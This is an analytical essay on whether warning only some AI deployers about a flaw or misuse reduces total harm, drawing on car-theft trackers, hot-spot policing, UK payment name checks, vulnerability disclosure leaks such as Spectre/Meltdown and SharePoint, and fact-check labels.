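If all deployers have the same amount to lose and some remain unwarned, total harm is 10(1 − *gs*) + *cs*, where *s* is the share of deployers warned, *g* is the fraction of turned-away attempts that attackers abandon, and *c* is the cost of hardening every deployer. Warning more deployers lowers total harm if 10*g* is greater than *c* and raises it if 10*g* is smaller. Turning an attack away counts as a benefit only if the attacker abandons it instead of moving to an unwarned deployer.

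Unwarned deployers are worse off even when total harm falls. If a warning reaches 90% of deployers and attackers abandon 80% of the attempts it turns away, total harm drops from 10 units to 2.8, not counting the cost of hardening. The unwarned 10% of deployers bear all of that 2.8, up from 1 unit before the warning.

### Hidden and visible car trackers

Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. If the car is stolen, police can switch the transmitter on and follow its signal. In the United States, cars with Lojack carried no outward sign of it, so thieves couldn't avoid them. Installing it did not make a particular car less likely to be stolen, so any fall in theft benefited car owners in general.

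Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack was available and more modestly in the rest of the state. According to NBER's summary of their work, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), every three trackers in a central city prevented about one theft a year. After Lojack arrived, theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. Other changes in those cities may account for some of those declines.

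Other crimes did not change much, so car thieves don't seem to have switched to burglary or robbery in large numbers. Police in Los Angeles also used the trackers to find 53 "chop shops", where thieves had cars taken apart for resale. Tracker buyers and their insurers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. Too few people bought trackers, as Shavell's model predicts for hidden precautions.

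Ford fitted the same tracking device to certain new models in four Mexican states, and its dealers advertised it, so thieves could tell which cars had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 to see where the thefts went. The risk of theft fell by 48% for cars with the tracker but rose by 52% for the same Ford models in states without the programme.

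Those percentages don't cancel out, because they apply to very different numbers of cars. Thieves had been stealing 247 cars of these models a year in the four states and 42 elsewhere. The programme prevented about 119 thefts a year and caused about 22, so roughly 18% of the prevented thefts moved elsewhere. Most of the increase was in states within 320 kilometres of the programme, where the risk for these models rose by 156%. The estimated increases farther away were smaller and not statistically significant.

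If attackers in the earlier example behaved like these thieves, 9 of the 50 attempts that the shopping deployers turned away would move to the medical deployers. Total harm would be 8.85 instead of 10. Even a visible warning to the group with less to lose would help slightly if hardening cost less than 1.15 units.

The 18% is less certain than it looks, because it counts only thefts of the same Ford models. Thieves took 3,873 other cars a year in the four states. Gonzalez-Navarro estimates that this number fell by 298, but the standard error is 236, so the data can't rule out a rise larger than the 119 thefts the trackers prevented. An earlier draft of the study, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of the ones prevented. The published estimate is the better guide, but the change between versions is a reason to treat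 both figures with some caution.

Gonzalez-Navarro thinks much of the demand came from the market for stolen parts. Someone who needs a door for a Ford Windstar can't use one from another car, which would explain why thieves looked for the same models in other states. Attackers who give up on a warned deployer may likewise look for another deployer with the same flaw. If their method works only on that flaw, they may pose little threat to deployers with different software.

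Ford paid for the tracking service for only one year, and about 60% of owners renewed it. Thieves could recognise the car model but couldn't tell which owners had renewed. The trackers reduced the risk of theft by 51% in the first year and 44% in the second, so owners who let the service lapse apparently kept most of the protection. A few deployers that miss a warning may likewise be fairly safe if attackers believe their group is protected, until attackers find out which ones missed it.

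### Crime around policed streets

Extra policing of "hot spots", the small places where crime is concentrated, is visible and covers only part of a city, so criminals could move to nearby streets. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests of such policing. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests, although the average effect was small. Where studies measured crime nearby, it was more likely to fall than to rise.

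One possible reason is that criminals don't know exactly where the extra patrols stop. Nearby streets would then get some protection, as cars without trackers did when the trackers were hidden. Cook and MacDonald, in *Public Safety Through Private Action*, also found little displacement of crime around 30 business districts in Los Angeles where property owners paid for extra security. They estimated the social benefits of that security at about 20 times its cost.

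A very large experiment in Bogotá had less encouraging results. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither. Their estimates suggest that crime, especially property crime, fell modestly on the treated streets and moved nearby. The researchers could rule out a fall of more than 2% in total crime.

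An earlier version, Blattman, Green and colleagues' *Place Based Interventions at Scale* (2019), reported suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5% across Bogotá. One of their interpretations is that a police presence deters crimes of passion more easily than crimes of calculation. Someone who attacks AI systems for money is probably closer to a property criminal, so the city's property crime may be a better guide to their behavior than the average hot spot.

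Displacement can also make a warning look more effective than it is. Suppose warned and unwarned deployers each suffer 50 attacks a month, and a warning causes 20 attacks to move. The warned group now suffers 30 and the unwarned group 70. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the warning prevents 40 attacks a month, when it prevents none. Gonzalez-Navarro avoided this problem by comparing each group of cars with its own past.

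### Scams and the UK's name check

The closest parallel to a partial warning is Confirmation of Payee, a British banking service that checks whether the name a payer enters matches the name on the receiving account and warns the payer if it doesn't. It helps against scams in which someone impersonates, for example, the victim's bank and persuades the victim to send money to the wrong account. If the receiving firm doesn't take part, the service has no name to check against.

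In August 2019 the Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest banking groups, which handled about 90% of the relevant transfers, to introduce the name check. Most of it was running by July 2020. The regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) reports that, between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, scam payments from customers of those banks to firms with the check fell in both number and value, while those to firms without it rose. The firms without it came to receive more of these payments than the six groups did, despite being much smaller. Banks and other payment firms overwhelmingly told the regulator that scams were moving away from firms with the check.

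By 2022 the firms without the check handled less than 5% of transfers by value but received 15% to 20% of the money lost to the relevant scams, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022). That gap alone doesn't prove displacement, because those firms may have had weaker defences all along. The change from one quarter to the next is better evidence, but it covers a short period during the pandemic, when scams were rising anyway, and the regulator says only that the figures may suggest that scammers moved.

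The partial rollout's effect on total scams is less clear. Relevant scams sent from the six groups kept increasing during 2020, though the regulator thinks they would probably have increased more without the check. It later estimated that the value of relevant scams was 10% to 17% lower at firms with the check, relative to firms without it, for periods ending between late 2021 and early 2022. By the second quarter of 2022, it could no longer find an effect. These estimates compare the two sets of firms, so they count any scam that moved twice, as in the example of the 20 attacks, and the true reduction was probably smaller.

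The same check also catches honest mistakes, such as a wrong digit in an account number. In its first full year at the six groups, the value of such misdirected payments fell by 35%. People who make these mistakes don't seek out banks that lack the check. For the same reason, a partial warning about an accidental failure, such as a model that misreads certain scans, is safer than one about misuse.

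Scammers changed their methods as well as their targets. Some told victims that the name didn't match because the account was new, and others found accounts that would produce a match. The Payment Systems Regulator lists this manipulation as one reason the name check may become less effective. Extending protection to everyone stops attackers from switching to unprotected targets, but they can still look for ways around it.

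In *Confirmation of Payee* (2022), the Payment Systems Regulator concluded that firms did not have enough incentive to join, even as scams moved to them and their fraud rose. Firms outside a voluntary reimbursement code were unlikely to bear any financial responsibility for the fraud they received, so much of the loss fell on other people. In October 2022 the regulator ordered about 400 more firms to join. It gave one year to the larger and more complex firms and to those where the check was likely to have the greatest effect, and two years to the rest.

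During the consultation, one respondent worried that publishing a list of firms with the check would show fraudsters which firms lacked it. Visible precautions create the same problem, and it gets worse as coverage grows, because a short list of gaps is more useful to an attacker than a long one. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Anti fraud tool Confirmation of Payee expanded to hundreds of more firms* reports that the check now protects over 99% of transactions in the two payment systems it covers, so such a list would now reveal very little.

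### What may be different about AI misuse

None of this evidence comes from AI. The behavior of thieves and fraudsters suggests that attackers would move between deployers, and that people banned by one developer would move to another developer's model. There are reasons to expect more movement with AI than with cars, and a few to expect less.

Distance seems to have limited the Mexican thieves, but it hardly matters online. Researchers found thousands of LiteLLM gateways by scanning the internet, and an attacker could presumably do the same. Testing defences is also less risky online. A burglar takes most of his risk before he discovers the safe, whereas someone who tries a jailbreak on a chatbot finds out within seconds whether it works and may risk only an account. Attackers may therefore be able to detect hidden hardening by trying a few targets.

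Hidden protection also deters attackers less when they lose little from a failed test. In Gonzalez-Navarro's 2008 draft, a thief steals only if *B*(1 − *P*) − *JP* is at least as large as the effort the theft takes, where *B* is the value of the theft, *P* is the chance of being caught, and *J* is the loss from being caught. Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 and takes an effort of 1. If 2% of targets have a hidden device that always catches the attacker, and prison is a loss of 1,000, the expression equals 9.8 − 20, which is negative, so the attacker stops. If the only penalty is losing an account worth 5, it equals 9.8 − 0.1, or 9.7, so the attacker carries on.

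So the American result, where trackers in a small percentage of cars protected all cars, probably won't carry over to warnings that only lead deployers to block an attack. It might carry over to warnings that help deployers or the police identify attackers. For example, a developer could quietly record misuse and pass on the evidence before closing the account, though the misuse would continue in the meantime.

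People who misuse a model as a tool, for instance to write scam messages, can also switch to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. Once someone has a copy on their own computer, no developer can close their account or add a safeguard to that copy. They would still have this option even if every developer were warned, so the total harm of 2 in the last row of the earlier table, where everyone has hardened, may not be achievable.

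How much this displacement matters depends on how well the alternative works. Suppose misusers make 100 attempts with a developer's model, 10% succeed, and each success causes 1 unit of harm. After a warning, the developer tightens its safeguards and the success rate falls to 2%. If all the misusers move to an open-weight model that works as well as the original did, total harm stays at 10. If attempts with the open-weight model succeed only 6% of the time, total harm falls to 6. If half of the misusers also lack the skill or equipment to run it and give up, total harm falls to 3. Moving misusers to a less effective tool still reduces harm, as long as the tool doesn't enable a new kind of harm.

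To document such a move, someone would have to identify the same person or campaign on both models and show that the switch came after a refusal or a ban. Evidence that a group uses several models is weaker, since the group may have used all of them from the start. A developer that closes an account sees the activity stop but can't tell from that whether the user has given up, opened a new account or downloaded another model.

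Even a well-documented case would show only that some misusers move, and judging a partial warning requires knowing what fraction do. The British regulator could estimate where scams went because it required the sending banks to report which firms had received the money. To make a similar estimate, AI developers would have to pool their records of banned users and attempted misuse, and those records would still miss anyone who had moved to a model running on their own machine.

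## When a warning leaks to attackers before everyone is protected

A partial warning can do harm by reaching attackers, even if they don't change targets. Each organisation that hears of a flaw early can protect itself, but it also adds another way for the warning to leak. An employee may pass it on, an intruder may read it in someone's email, or a fix may show attackers where to look. Attackers can then use the flaw against deployers that haven't yet heard of it.

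### A model of leaks

Suppose 100 deployers run the same flawed software. Its maker will send all of them a fix in a month and can privately warn *n* of them before then. Each warned deployer protects itself immediately and without loss, but has a 2% chance of leaking the warning to attackers. Attackers also have a 10% chance of finding the flaw on their own during the month. If they learn of it either way, every deployer still exposed loses 1.

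The chance that no recipient leaks is 0.98ⁿ, so the expected total loss is

(100 − *n*)[0.1 + 0.9(1 − 0.98ⁿ)]

The term in square brackets is the chance that attackers learn of the flaw. Attackers find it themselves 10% of the time, and in the other 90% they learn of it only if the warning leaks.

| Deployers warned | Chance that attackers learn of the flaw | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
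| 10 | 26% | 23.8 |
| 36 | 57% | 36.2 |
| 50 | 67% | 33.6 |
| 75 | 80% | 20.1 |
| 89 | 85% | 9.4 |
| 100 | 88% | 0 |

The first warning reduces its recipient's expected loss by 0.1. It also raises the risk to each of the other 99 deployers by 1.8 percentage points, which adds almost 1.8 to their combined expected loss. Total harm keeps rising until the maker has warned 36 deployers, and it falls below its starting level only when the maker has warned 89. At the peak, each unwarned deployer has an expected loss of 0.57, compared with 0.1 if the maker had warned nobody.

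With these figures, a maker that can reach only half of the deployers does less harm by keeping quiet. A maker that has already reached 90 of the 100 deployers should hurry to reach the other ten, because each further warning removes far more risk than it adds. LiteLLM aimed for full coverage in October 2026, when it tried to tell every affected customer about its private fix.

### When leaks matter less

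The result depends heavily on the 2%:

| Leak chance per recipient | Loss with 10 warned | Loss with 50 warned | Highest loss | Warnings needed to bring the loss below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23.8 | 33.6 | 36.2 | 89 |
| 0.5% | 13.0 | 15.0 | 15.9 | 74 |
| 0.2% | 10.6 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 43 |
| 0.1% | 9.8 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1 |

If the chance of a leak is below about one in 900, every warning lowers total harm. Real leak chances may often be that low. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of flaws to the companies that can fix them. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) told the US Senate that he knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had privately notified, across tens of thousands of cases over 30 years. But he could count only the leaks that came to light, and attackers probably have little interest in most of the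 flaws in those cases. He also accepted that the risk of a leak grows as more people and organisations are told.

A shorter delay lowers the losses without changing the pattern much. If the delay is three days instead of a month, and the chances of discovery and of a leak shrink to match, losses total 1.0 with nobody warned and peak at 5.3 with 46 deployers warned. A partial warning is still worse than none until it reaches 95 deployers, but it can do much less damage than with a month's delay. Manion likewise recommends shorter embargoes when more parties are involved.

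Leaks also matter less when attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway. If the chance of a leak is 2%, every warning helps once attackers have about a two-thirds chance of finding the flaw on their own. If they are already exploiting it everywhere, they learn nothing new from a leak.

It also helps if each recipient can protect many others. Suppose ten hosting companies each run the software for ten of the deployers, and each company has a 2% chance of leaking. Warning one company protects ten deployers but adds only one possible source of a leak. The total never rises above 10.9, and it is below 10 once five companies have been warned.

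### Selling warnings to subscribers

So far the leaks have been accidents, but a company that sells warnings may have a reason to leak on purpose. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compares such a company, which pays researchers for reports of flaws and warns only its subscribers, with a public body like CERT/CC, which pays nothing for reports and warns everyone for free.

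In their model, a researcher and a hacker race to find a single flaw, and each tries harder when the expected gain is larger. Users differ in how much they would lose in an attack. The seller, which has no competitors, sets the researcher's reward and the subscription fee to maximize its profit.

Suppose the researcher has a 50% chance of finding the flaw and the hacker has a 40% chance. Both find it in 20% of cases, and the researcher is first in half of those. If the seller keeps the flaws it buys secret, a subscription helps only in that 10% of cases. In the rest, either the hacker never finds the flaw or he attacks before the seller can warn anyone. If the seller leaks every flaw it buys, a subscription helps whenever the researcher finds the flaw first, which is 40% of the time, so users will pay four times as much for it.

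In this model, whether or not the seller leaks, it earns the most by charging a fee that only the third of users with the most to lose will pay. The warning protects these users, who would bear about 70% of the losses if the hacker attacked everyone. The remaining users get no warning, and a leak exposes them to attacks that might not otherwise have happened.

Kannan and Telang found that users almost always do worse with a leaking seller than with the public body. This can hold even if nobody reports flaws for free, which leaves the public body with no warnings to give. For one set of illustrative figures in their paper, their formulas give a total user loss of 1.96 with the seller and 1.19 without it. About a quarter of the 1.96 is subscription fees, which are income for the seller, but even excluding these, users lose 1.45.

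A seller that doesn't leak does better than the public body when few people would report flaws for free. It does worse when many would, because its fee keeps most users from hearing about flaws that the public body would have announced. The best arrangement in the model is a public body that pays for reports and warns everyone.

The case against sellers is weaker if leaking harms them. In the model, a seller that leaks faces no lawsuit and loses no customers. Kannan and Telang considered the first assumption realistic in 2005 because they knew of no legal liability for such a leak. Reputation may matter more, because a security company caught exposing non-subscribers might lose both its customers and the people who supply it with information about flaws.

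### What attack records show

Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, looked for signs of such leaks in 2.4 billion security alerts from 2006 and 2007. The alerts came from several thousand clients of one security company and were triggered whenever traffic matched the pattern of a known attack. Two companies, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, were then paying researchers for flaws. If these two buyers often leaked what they bought, attackers should have used those flaws more often, or sooner, than other flaws.

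Attackers were not clearly more or less likely to exploit flaws that had come through one of the buyers. Those flaws produced about 28% fewer alerts, and there was weak evidence that the first attacks on them came later. The researchers afterwards reported a lower risk of exploitation as well.

This is fairly good evidence against frequent, damaging leaks by those two companies. It is weaker evidence on whether warning a few people is better than warning nobody, because the comparison was with flaws that became public in other ways. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* has the same limitation. It reports that attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of their potential targets after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. According to Ransbotham and colleagues, a model by Cavusoglu and others suggests that finding flaws earlier is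 beneficial but telling only subscribers about them may not be.

Protective measures can leak information too. In the alert data, the odds of exploitation were about three times as high for flaws that already had a detection pattern when they became public. Ransbotham and colleagues see this as some evidence that attackers study the patterns. Another possible explanation is that security companies write patterns first for the flaws they expect attackers to use.

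Patches pose a similar risk. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, recorded attacks on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attackers. They followed 328 flaws over nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Attacks jumped when a vendor patched a flaw that had been secret, then gradually declined. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication for flaws with a patch and 40 days for flaws without one, which suggests that attackers learned from the patches.

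Arora and colleagues' estimates are uncertain because attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks in some of their analyses and increased them in another. In their simplest comparison, patching a secret flaw added 0.25 attacks a day, but this increase was not statistically significant. However, AI makes it more plausible that a patch will reveal the flaw it fixes, as LiteLLM feared.

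If attackers can exploit the flaw as soon as the fix is public, warning nobody early is riskier than the first example implied. Suppose 20 of the 100 deployers are slow to install fixes. Keeping quiet for the month now leads to an expected loss of 28, with 10 from attacks during the month and 18 from attacks on the slow deployers afterwards. Warning just those 20 in advance reduces the total to 14.9 if each has a 0.5% chance of leaking, but raises it to 31.9 if each has a 2% chance. So when leaks are rare, it may be best to warn the slowest deployers early.

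### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017, a Google security team told Intel about flaws in its processors, later named Spectre and Meltdown, that could let one program read another's data. Cloud companies were especially exposed because they run many customers' programs on the same machine. According to Intel (2018), a core group of companies first worked on fixes. Intel then told certain computer makers and cloud providers, which agreed to keep the information confidential until January 9, 2018. The news leaked, and the flaws became public on January 3.

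Microsoft, Amazon and Lenovo were among the companies that knew about the Spectre and Meltdown chip flaws before the public announcement. The Chinese cloud company Alibaba also knew, according to one unnamed source in Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. The chip designer ARM told some of its customers within ten days of learning of the flaws, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). The US government's computer emergency team and CERT/CC both found out from the public announcement.

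Many smaller cloud companies did too. DigitalOcean's *A Message About Intel Security Findings* records how one of them fixed its machines. On January 3 the company wrote that it had learned of a possible flaw that week and that Intel's embargo had limited its understanding. It began restarting its machines with fixes on February 5 and finished on April 17. The lack of warning explains only part of this delay, since Intel also had to withdraw an update that made computers unstable.

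The chief technology officer of Joyent, another cloud company, told the Journal that others had gotten "a six-month head start". Digital Journal reported that Theo de Raadt, who leads the OpenBSD operating system project, called the handling "selective disclosure" rather than responsible disclosure. Several of the excluded companies formed a group to share what they knew. DatacenterDynamics, in *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*, names DigitalOcean, Linode and OVH among the first to join. In *Update on Spectre and Meltdown mitigations*, Exoscale blames Intel's poor communication for leaving almost everyone uninformed. It says the group also coordinated with the processor makers.

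Intel defended the embargo with reasoning much like the leak model. It told only companies that could help protect users, and argued that telling more companies would have increased the risk of a leak without producing fixes sooner. It also knew of no attacks that used the flaws. The risk of a leak is a good reason not to tell people who can't act on a warning. It is a less convincing reason not to tell companies like DigitalOcean, which had to test fixes and restart thousands of customers' servers, and could have planned that work in advance.

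Manion thought the process had gone reasonably well but had put too much weight on preventing leaks. The surprise took up the time of people who might have been dealing with more urgent problems, and it led to bad advice. The government's emergency team at first linked to guidance that replacing the processor was the only way to remove the flaws fully, and later told users to install patches instead. Manion would have told more companies and at least the US government, and accepted a higher risk of a leak. He doubted that such a large case could have stayed secret for long, since public information about it had begun to appear in November.

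News of Spectre and Meltdown came out six days before the planned announcement. Microsoft has a programme that gives some governments five days' notice of flaws, but that notice would have come after the news was out.

A former employee of the US National Security Agency told the Journal that the Chinese government almost certainly knew about Intel's talks with Chinese companies, because it monitors such communications. This was an inference, and the security researchers who raised the concern had no evidence that anyone had misused the information. The leak that did happen informed the public and attackers at the same time, so the known harm from leaving people out was delay, confusion and a disadvantage for smaller competitors. This supports the view that warning more people would have been better, but not that warning nobody would have been, because no fixes would have been ready without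 the early group.

### Microsoft's early notices and the SharePoint attacks

The Microsoft Active Protections Program tells security companies about flaws in Microsoft's products before the public learns of them, so the companies can update the protection they sell. Like the hosting companies in the earlier example, each recipient can protect many others. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, and some people suspected the programme had helped the attackers.

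The timing of the attacks raised the suspicion of a leak. A researcher demonstrated a SharePoint flaw at a hacking contest in May. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reports that Microsoft notified the programme's members on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and that the first attacks also came on July 7, a day before the fix. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, one of the two buyers of flaws in the alert study, thought a member had probably misused the information. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported on July 25, citing unnamed people, that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak.

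The established facts don't show that Microsoft's security alert leaked. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports Microsoft's account that attackers tried to exploit SharePoint servers as early as July 7. But the attackers may have learned of the flaw from someone connected with the contest, or found it themselves.

A leak also can't explain everything that followed, because Microsoft's fix was incomplete. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) reports that the attackers exploited weaknesses the July 8 update had only partly addressed. By the time the attacks became widespread, anyone could study that update, and organisations that had installed it promptly were still exposed. Even if a leak explains the attacks of July 7, many of the later ones might have happened without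 it.

Microsoft nevertheless changed the programme that month. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025), a spokesman said the company would limit access for members in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, which would include China. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports that Chinese members no longer receive code demonstrating a flaw, and instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch.

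The change does not prove that a Chinese member leaked. Microsoft had reasons to worry whatever happened in July, since a member can keep its promise to Microsoft and still have to tell its government. TecnetOne's *Microsoft Tightens Security After SharePoint Attacks Linked to China* says Microsoft had also blamed a Chinese company for a leak in 2012, and that people suspected another leak from the programme during attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software in 2021.

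In the leak model, warning ten deployers that each have a 0.1% chance of leaking lowers the total loss from 10 to 9.8, but adding an eleventh with a 20% chance raises it to 25.6. The harm from one unreliable recipient can therefore outweigh the benefit of warning all the others, which is why a company might exclude a few recipients and keep the rest. But excluding security companies by country delays protection for their customers, most of whom have nothing to do with any leak.

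### Early access to a model that finds flaws

In 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its AI model Claude Mythos Preview to chosen defenders. The argument for a restricted release is that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Such a release involves the same trade-off as a private warning, but on a larger scale, because a capable model can find many flaws rather than the one a warning describes.

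A defender who leaks a single finding puts the users of one program at risk, while an attacker who gains access to the model itself endangers the users of every program in which the model can find a serious flaw. A developer can reduce this second risk by monitoring how recipients use the model and closing accounts that look compromised, but it has no similar control over a warning it has already sent.

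Organisations without access can still benefit when a defender with access finds a flaw in widely used software and reports it to the maintainers, who can publish a fix for everyone. If the defender fixes only its own copy, the others get no protection and face the added risk of a leak. Even with a public fix, they may be protected later than those with access, as the smaller cloud companies were in 2018, because they start work on the same day as the attackers. A restricted release therefore does more good if recipients must report what they find and maintainers have enough staff to handle the reports.

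The case for keeping the group small also weakens as other models improve, because attackers become more likely to find the same flaws without a leak. Suppose each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking. If attackers have a 10% chance of finding a flaw unaided, warning ten of the 100 deployers raises the expected loss from 10 to 13. If they have a 50% chance, the same ten warnings lower it from 50 to about 47. Once the attackers' chance exceeds about one in three, every additional warning lowers the expected loss, even if recipients are still as likely to leak.

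## How unwarned deployers respond to silence and to new customers

A partial warning can harm the deployers that don't receive it even if no attacker changes targets and no information leaks. They may take the lack of a warning as a sign that they are safe and become less careful. They may also gain customers who leave a warned deployer because its new precautions are inconvenient, which raises total harm if the new deployer is riskier for those customers than the old one.

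### Silence as evidence

Suppose a deployer thinks there is a 10% chance that its AI model has a serious flaw, and believes that if there were one, someone would tell it 90% of the time. It hears nothing. Out of 1,000 deployers in this position, 100 would have a flaw and 90 of those would hear about it. That leaves 910 that hear nothing, of which 10 have a flaw. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

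(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%

This is correct if the deployer is on the sender's list. If it was never on the list, it would have heard nothing whether or not there was a flaw, so the chance of a flaw is still 10%.

The mistake does harm once the deployer acts on it. Suppose that checking the model's output by hand costs $2,000 and reduces the loss from a flaw from $60,000 to $10,000. Checking is worth the money whenever the chance of a flaw is above 4%. A deployer that puts the chance at 10% checks, and its expected cost is $3,000. After receiving no warning, it lowers its estimate to 1.1% and stops checking. If it was never on the list to be warned, the chance is still 10%, and its expected cost rises to $6,000.

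Suppose every deployer believes it is on the list, but only some are, and those that receive a warning fix the flaw at no cost. Deployers on the list have an expected cost of $600, because 1% of them have a flaw that nobody reports. The others have an expected cost of $6,000. Warning only the deployers on the list lowers the average cost from the original $3,000 if the list covers more than five-ninths of deployers (about 56%), and raises it if the list covers fewer.

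The harm disappears if deployers know whether they are on the list. Those that aren't keep checking, and each addition to the list lowers the average loss. Knowing only what share of deployers the list covers is also enough to prevent net harm, because deployers would then stop checking only if the list covered more than about 69% of them, when the savings outweigh the harm from the flaws they miss. Net harm therefore arises when deployers overestimate coverage. A sender can reduce this overestimate with little effort by saying which customers it has tried to reach, as LiteLLM did when it asked affected customers who had heard nothing to write in. If a public list would help attackers find unwarned deployers, the sender can answer each deployer privately.

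### Labels on only some false headlines

Social media companies face a similar problem when they label false news. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether warnings on some false headlines make people trust unlabelled headlines more. In the paper's formal model, a reader who follows Bayes' rule believes a labelled headline less and an unlabelled one more, because fact-checkers may have checked the unlabelled one and found it true.

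The first study had 5,271 American participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each person rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no labels. In the other group, six of the false headlines carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the labelled headlines had an average rating of 0.187 and the unlabelled false headlines in the same group averaged 0.229, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in the group without labels. Both differences from the group without labels are small but statistically significant.

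The second study used a more obvious label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content online, saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said which they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and a third saw those stamps plus "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines. The table gives the percentage of false headlines that people would consider sharing.

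| Group | Stamped false headlines | Unstamped false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| No stamps | – | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" stamps only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps | 13.7% | 26.9% |

When there were only "FALSE" stamps, 38% of participants thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps cut this to 16% and removed the effect, but it also made people less willing to share true headlines without a stamp.

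Readers had some reason to trust the unstamped headlines more. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. But readers couldn't tell which four were false, so those gained credibility too. A flawed deployer missing from the sender's list gains credibility in much the same way.

Pennycook and colleagues estimate that labelling fewer than a third of false headlines increases overall belief in false news and its spread. In the second study, a label lowered sharing by 13.7 percentage points and its absence raised sharing by 6.4, which implies a threshold of about 32%. The first study's ratings imply about 21%. These thresholds may not hold when labels are very rare, because people who know that most headlines go unchecked have little reason to trust an unlabelled one. Participants in the second study were told that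 fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines.

The studies are only a loose guide to partial warnings. Everyone in a group saw labels on some items, whereas a partial warning reaches only some deployers. A deployer that has never heard of a warning scheme has no reason to infer anything from silence. The closest match to the participants is probably a deployer that runs several AI models, often gets warnings about one, and assumes the others are fine. The participants also lost nothing if they were wrong, and their answers don't show how many firms would cancel a safety check.

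The "TRUE" stamp suggests that a sender can usefully tell a deployer when it has tested the deployer's version and found it unaffected. Doing so leaves less doubt about what silence means for everyone else.

### Customers who leave for a riskier rival

Suppose two deployers offer the same service and each have half of the users. In a year, 2% of the safer deployer's users suffer harm, and 4% of the other's do, so the average risk is 3%. A sender warns the safer deployer, which halves its risk to 1%. But its precautions slow the service and cause it to refuse some harmless requests, so some users move to the rival.

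| Share of the safer deployer's users who leave | Average risk |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| A fifth | 2.8% |
| A third | 3.0% |
| Half | 3.25% |
| All | 4.0% |

Each user who stays gains one percentage point of safety, and each user who leaves loses two. If more than a third of users leave, average safety is lower than before the warning, even though the warned deployer has become safer and the rival has changed nothing.

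To see when this can't happen, let *a* be the warned deployer's risk before the warning, *a*′ its risk afterwards, *b* the rival's risk, and *x* the share of users who leave. The average change for the warned deployer's original users is

(1 − *x*)(*a*′ − *a*) + *x*(*b* − *a*)

The first part can't be positive if the precautions work. The second part can't be positive if the rival was no riskier to begin with, because *b* is then no greater than *a*. The rival's own users are unaffected as long as *b* stays the same. Under these three conditions, total harm can't rise, whatever the value of *x*. If the rival was riskier, harm rises once *x* is greater than (*a* − *a*′)/(*b* − *a*′), which is one-third in the example.

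It therefore matters which deployer gets the warning. If the sender had warned the riskier one, and it had halved its risk to 2%, the average would have fallen to 2% no matter how many of its users left. If both had received the warning and halved their risks, the average would have been 1.5%, and users would have had less reason to move because both services would have slowed down.

The rival also has to stay as safe as it was. Suppose both deployers start at 2% risk, the warned one cuts its risk to 1%, and half of its users move to the rival. If these newcomers overload the rival's human reviewers, as in the earlier crowding examples, and raise its risk to 3%, average risk rises from 2% to 2.5%.

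All of these figures are invented. They show that the warning would raise total harm only if many users left and the rival were much riskier, but they don't show how often either is true. A deployer could keep more of its users by explaining why the service has become slower, though an embargo may forbid this. Unless the warning comes with a duty to act, the deployer might also ignore it to avoid losing customers, which would leave the average risk at 3%.

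### What rivals know about each other

Developers face the same pressure, since one that spends more time on safety may lose its lead. Researchers have used several models of technology races to study whether information makes this pressure worse.

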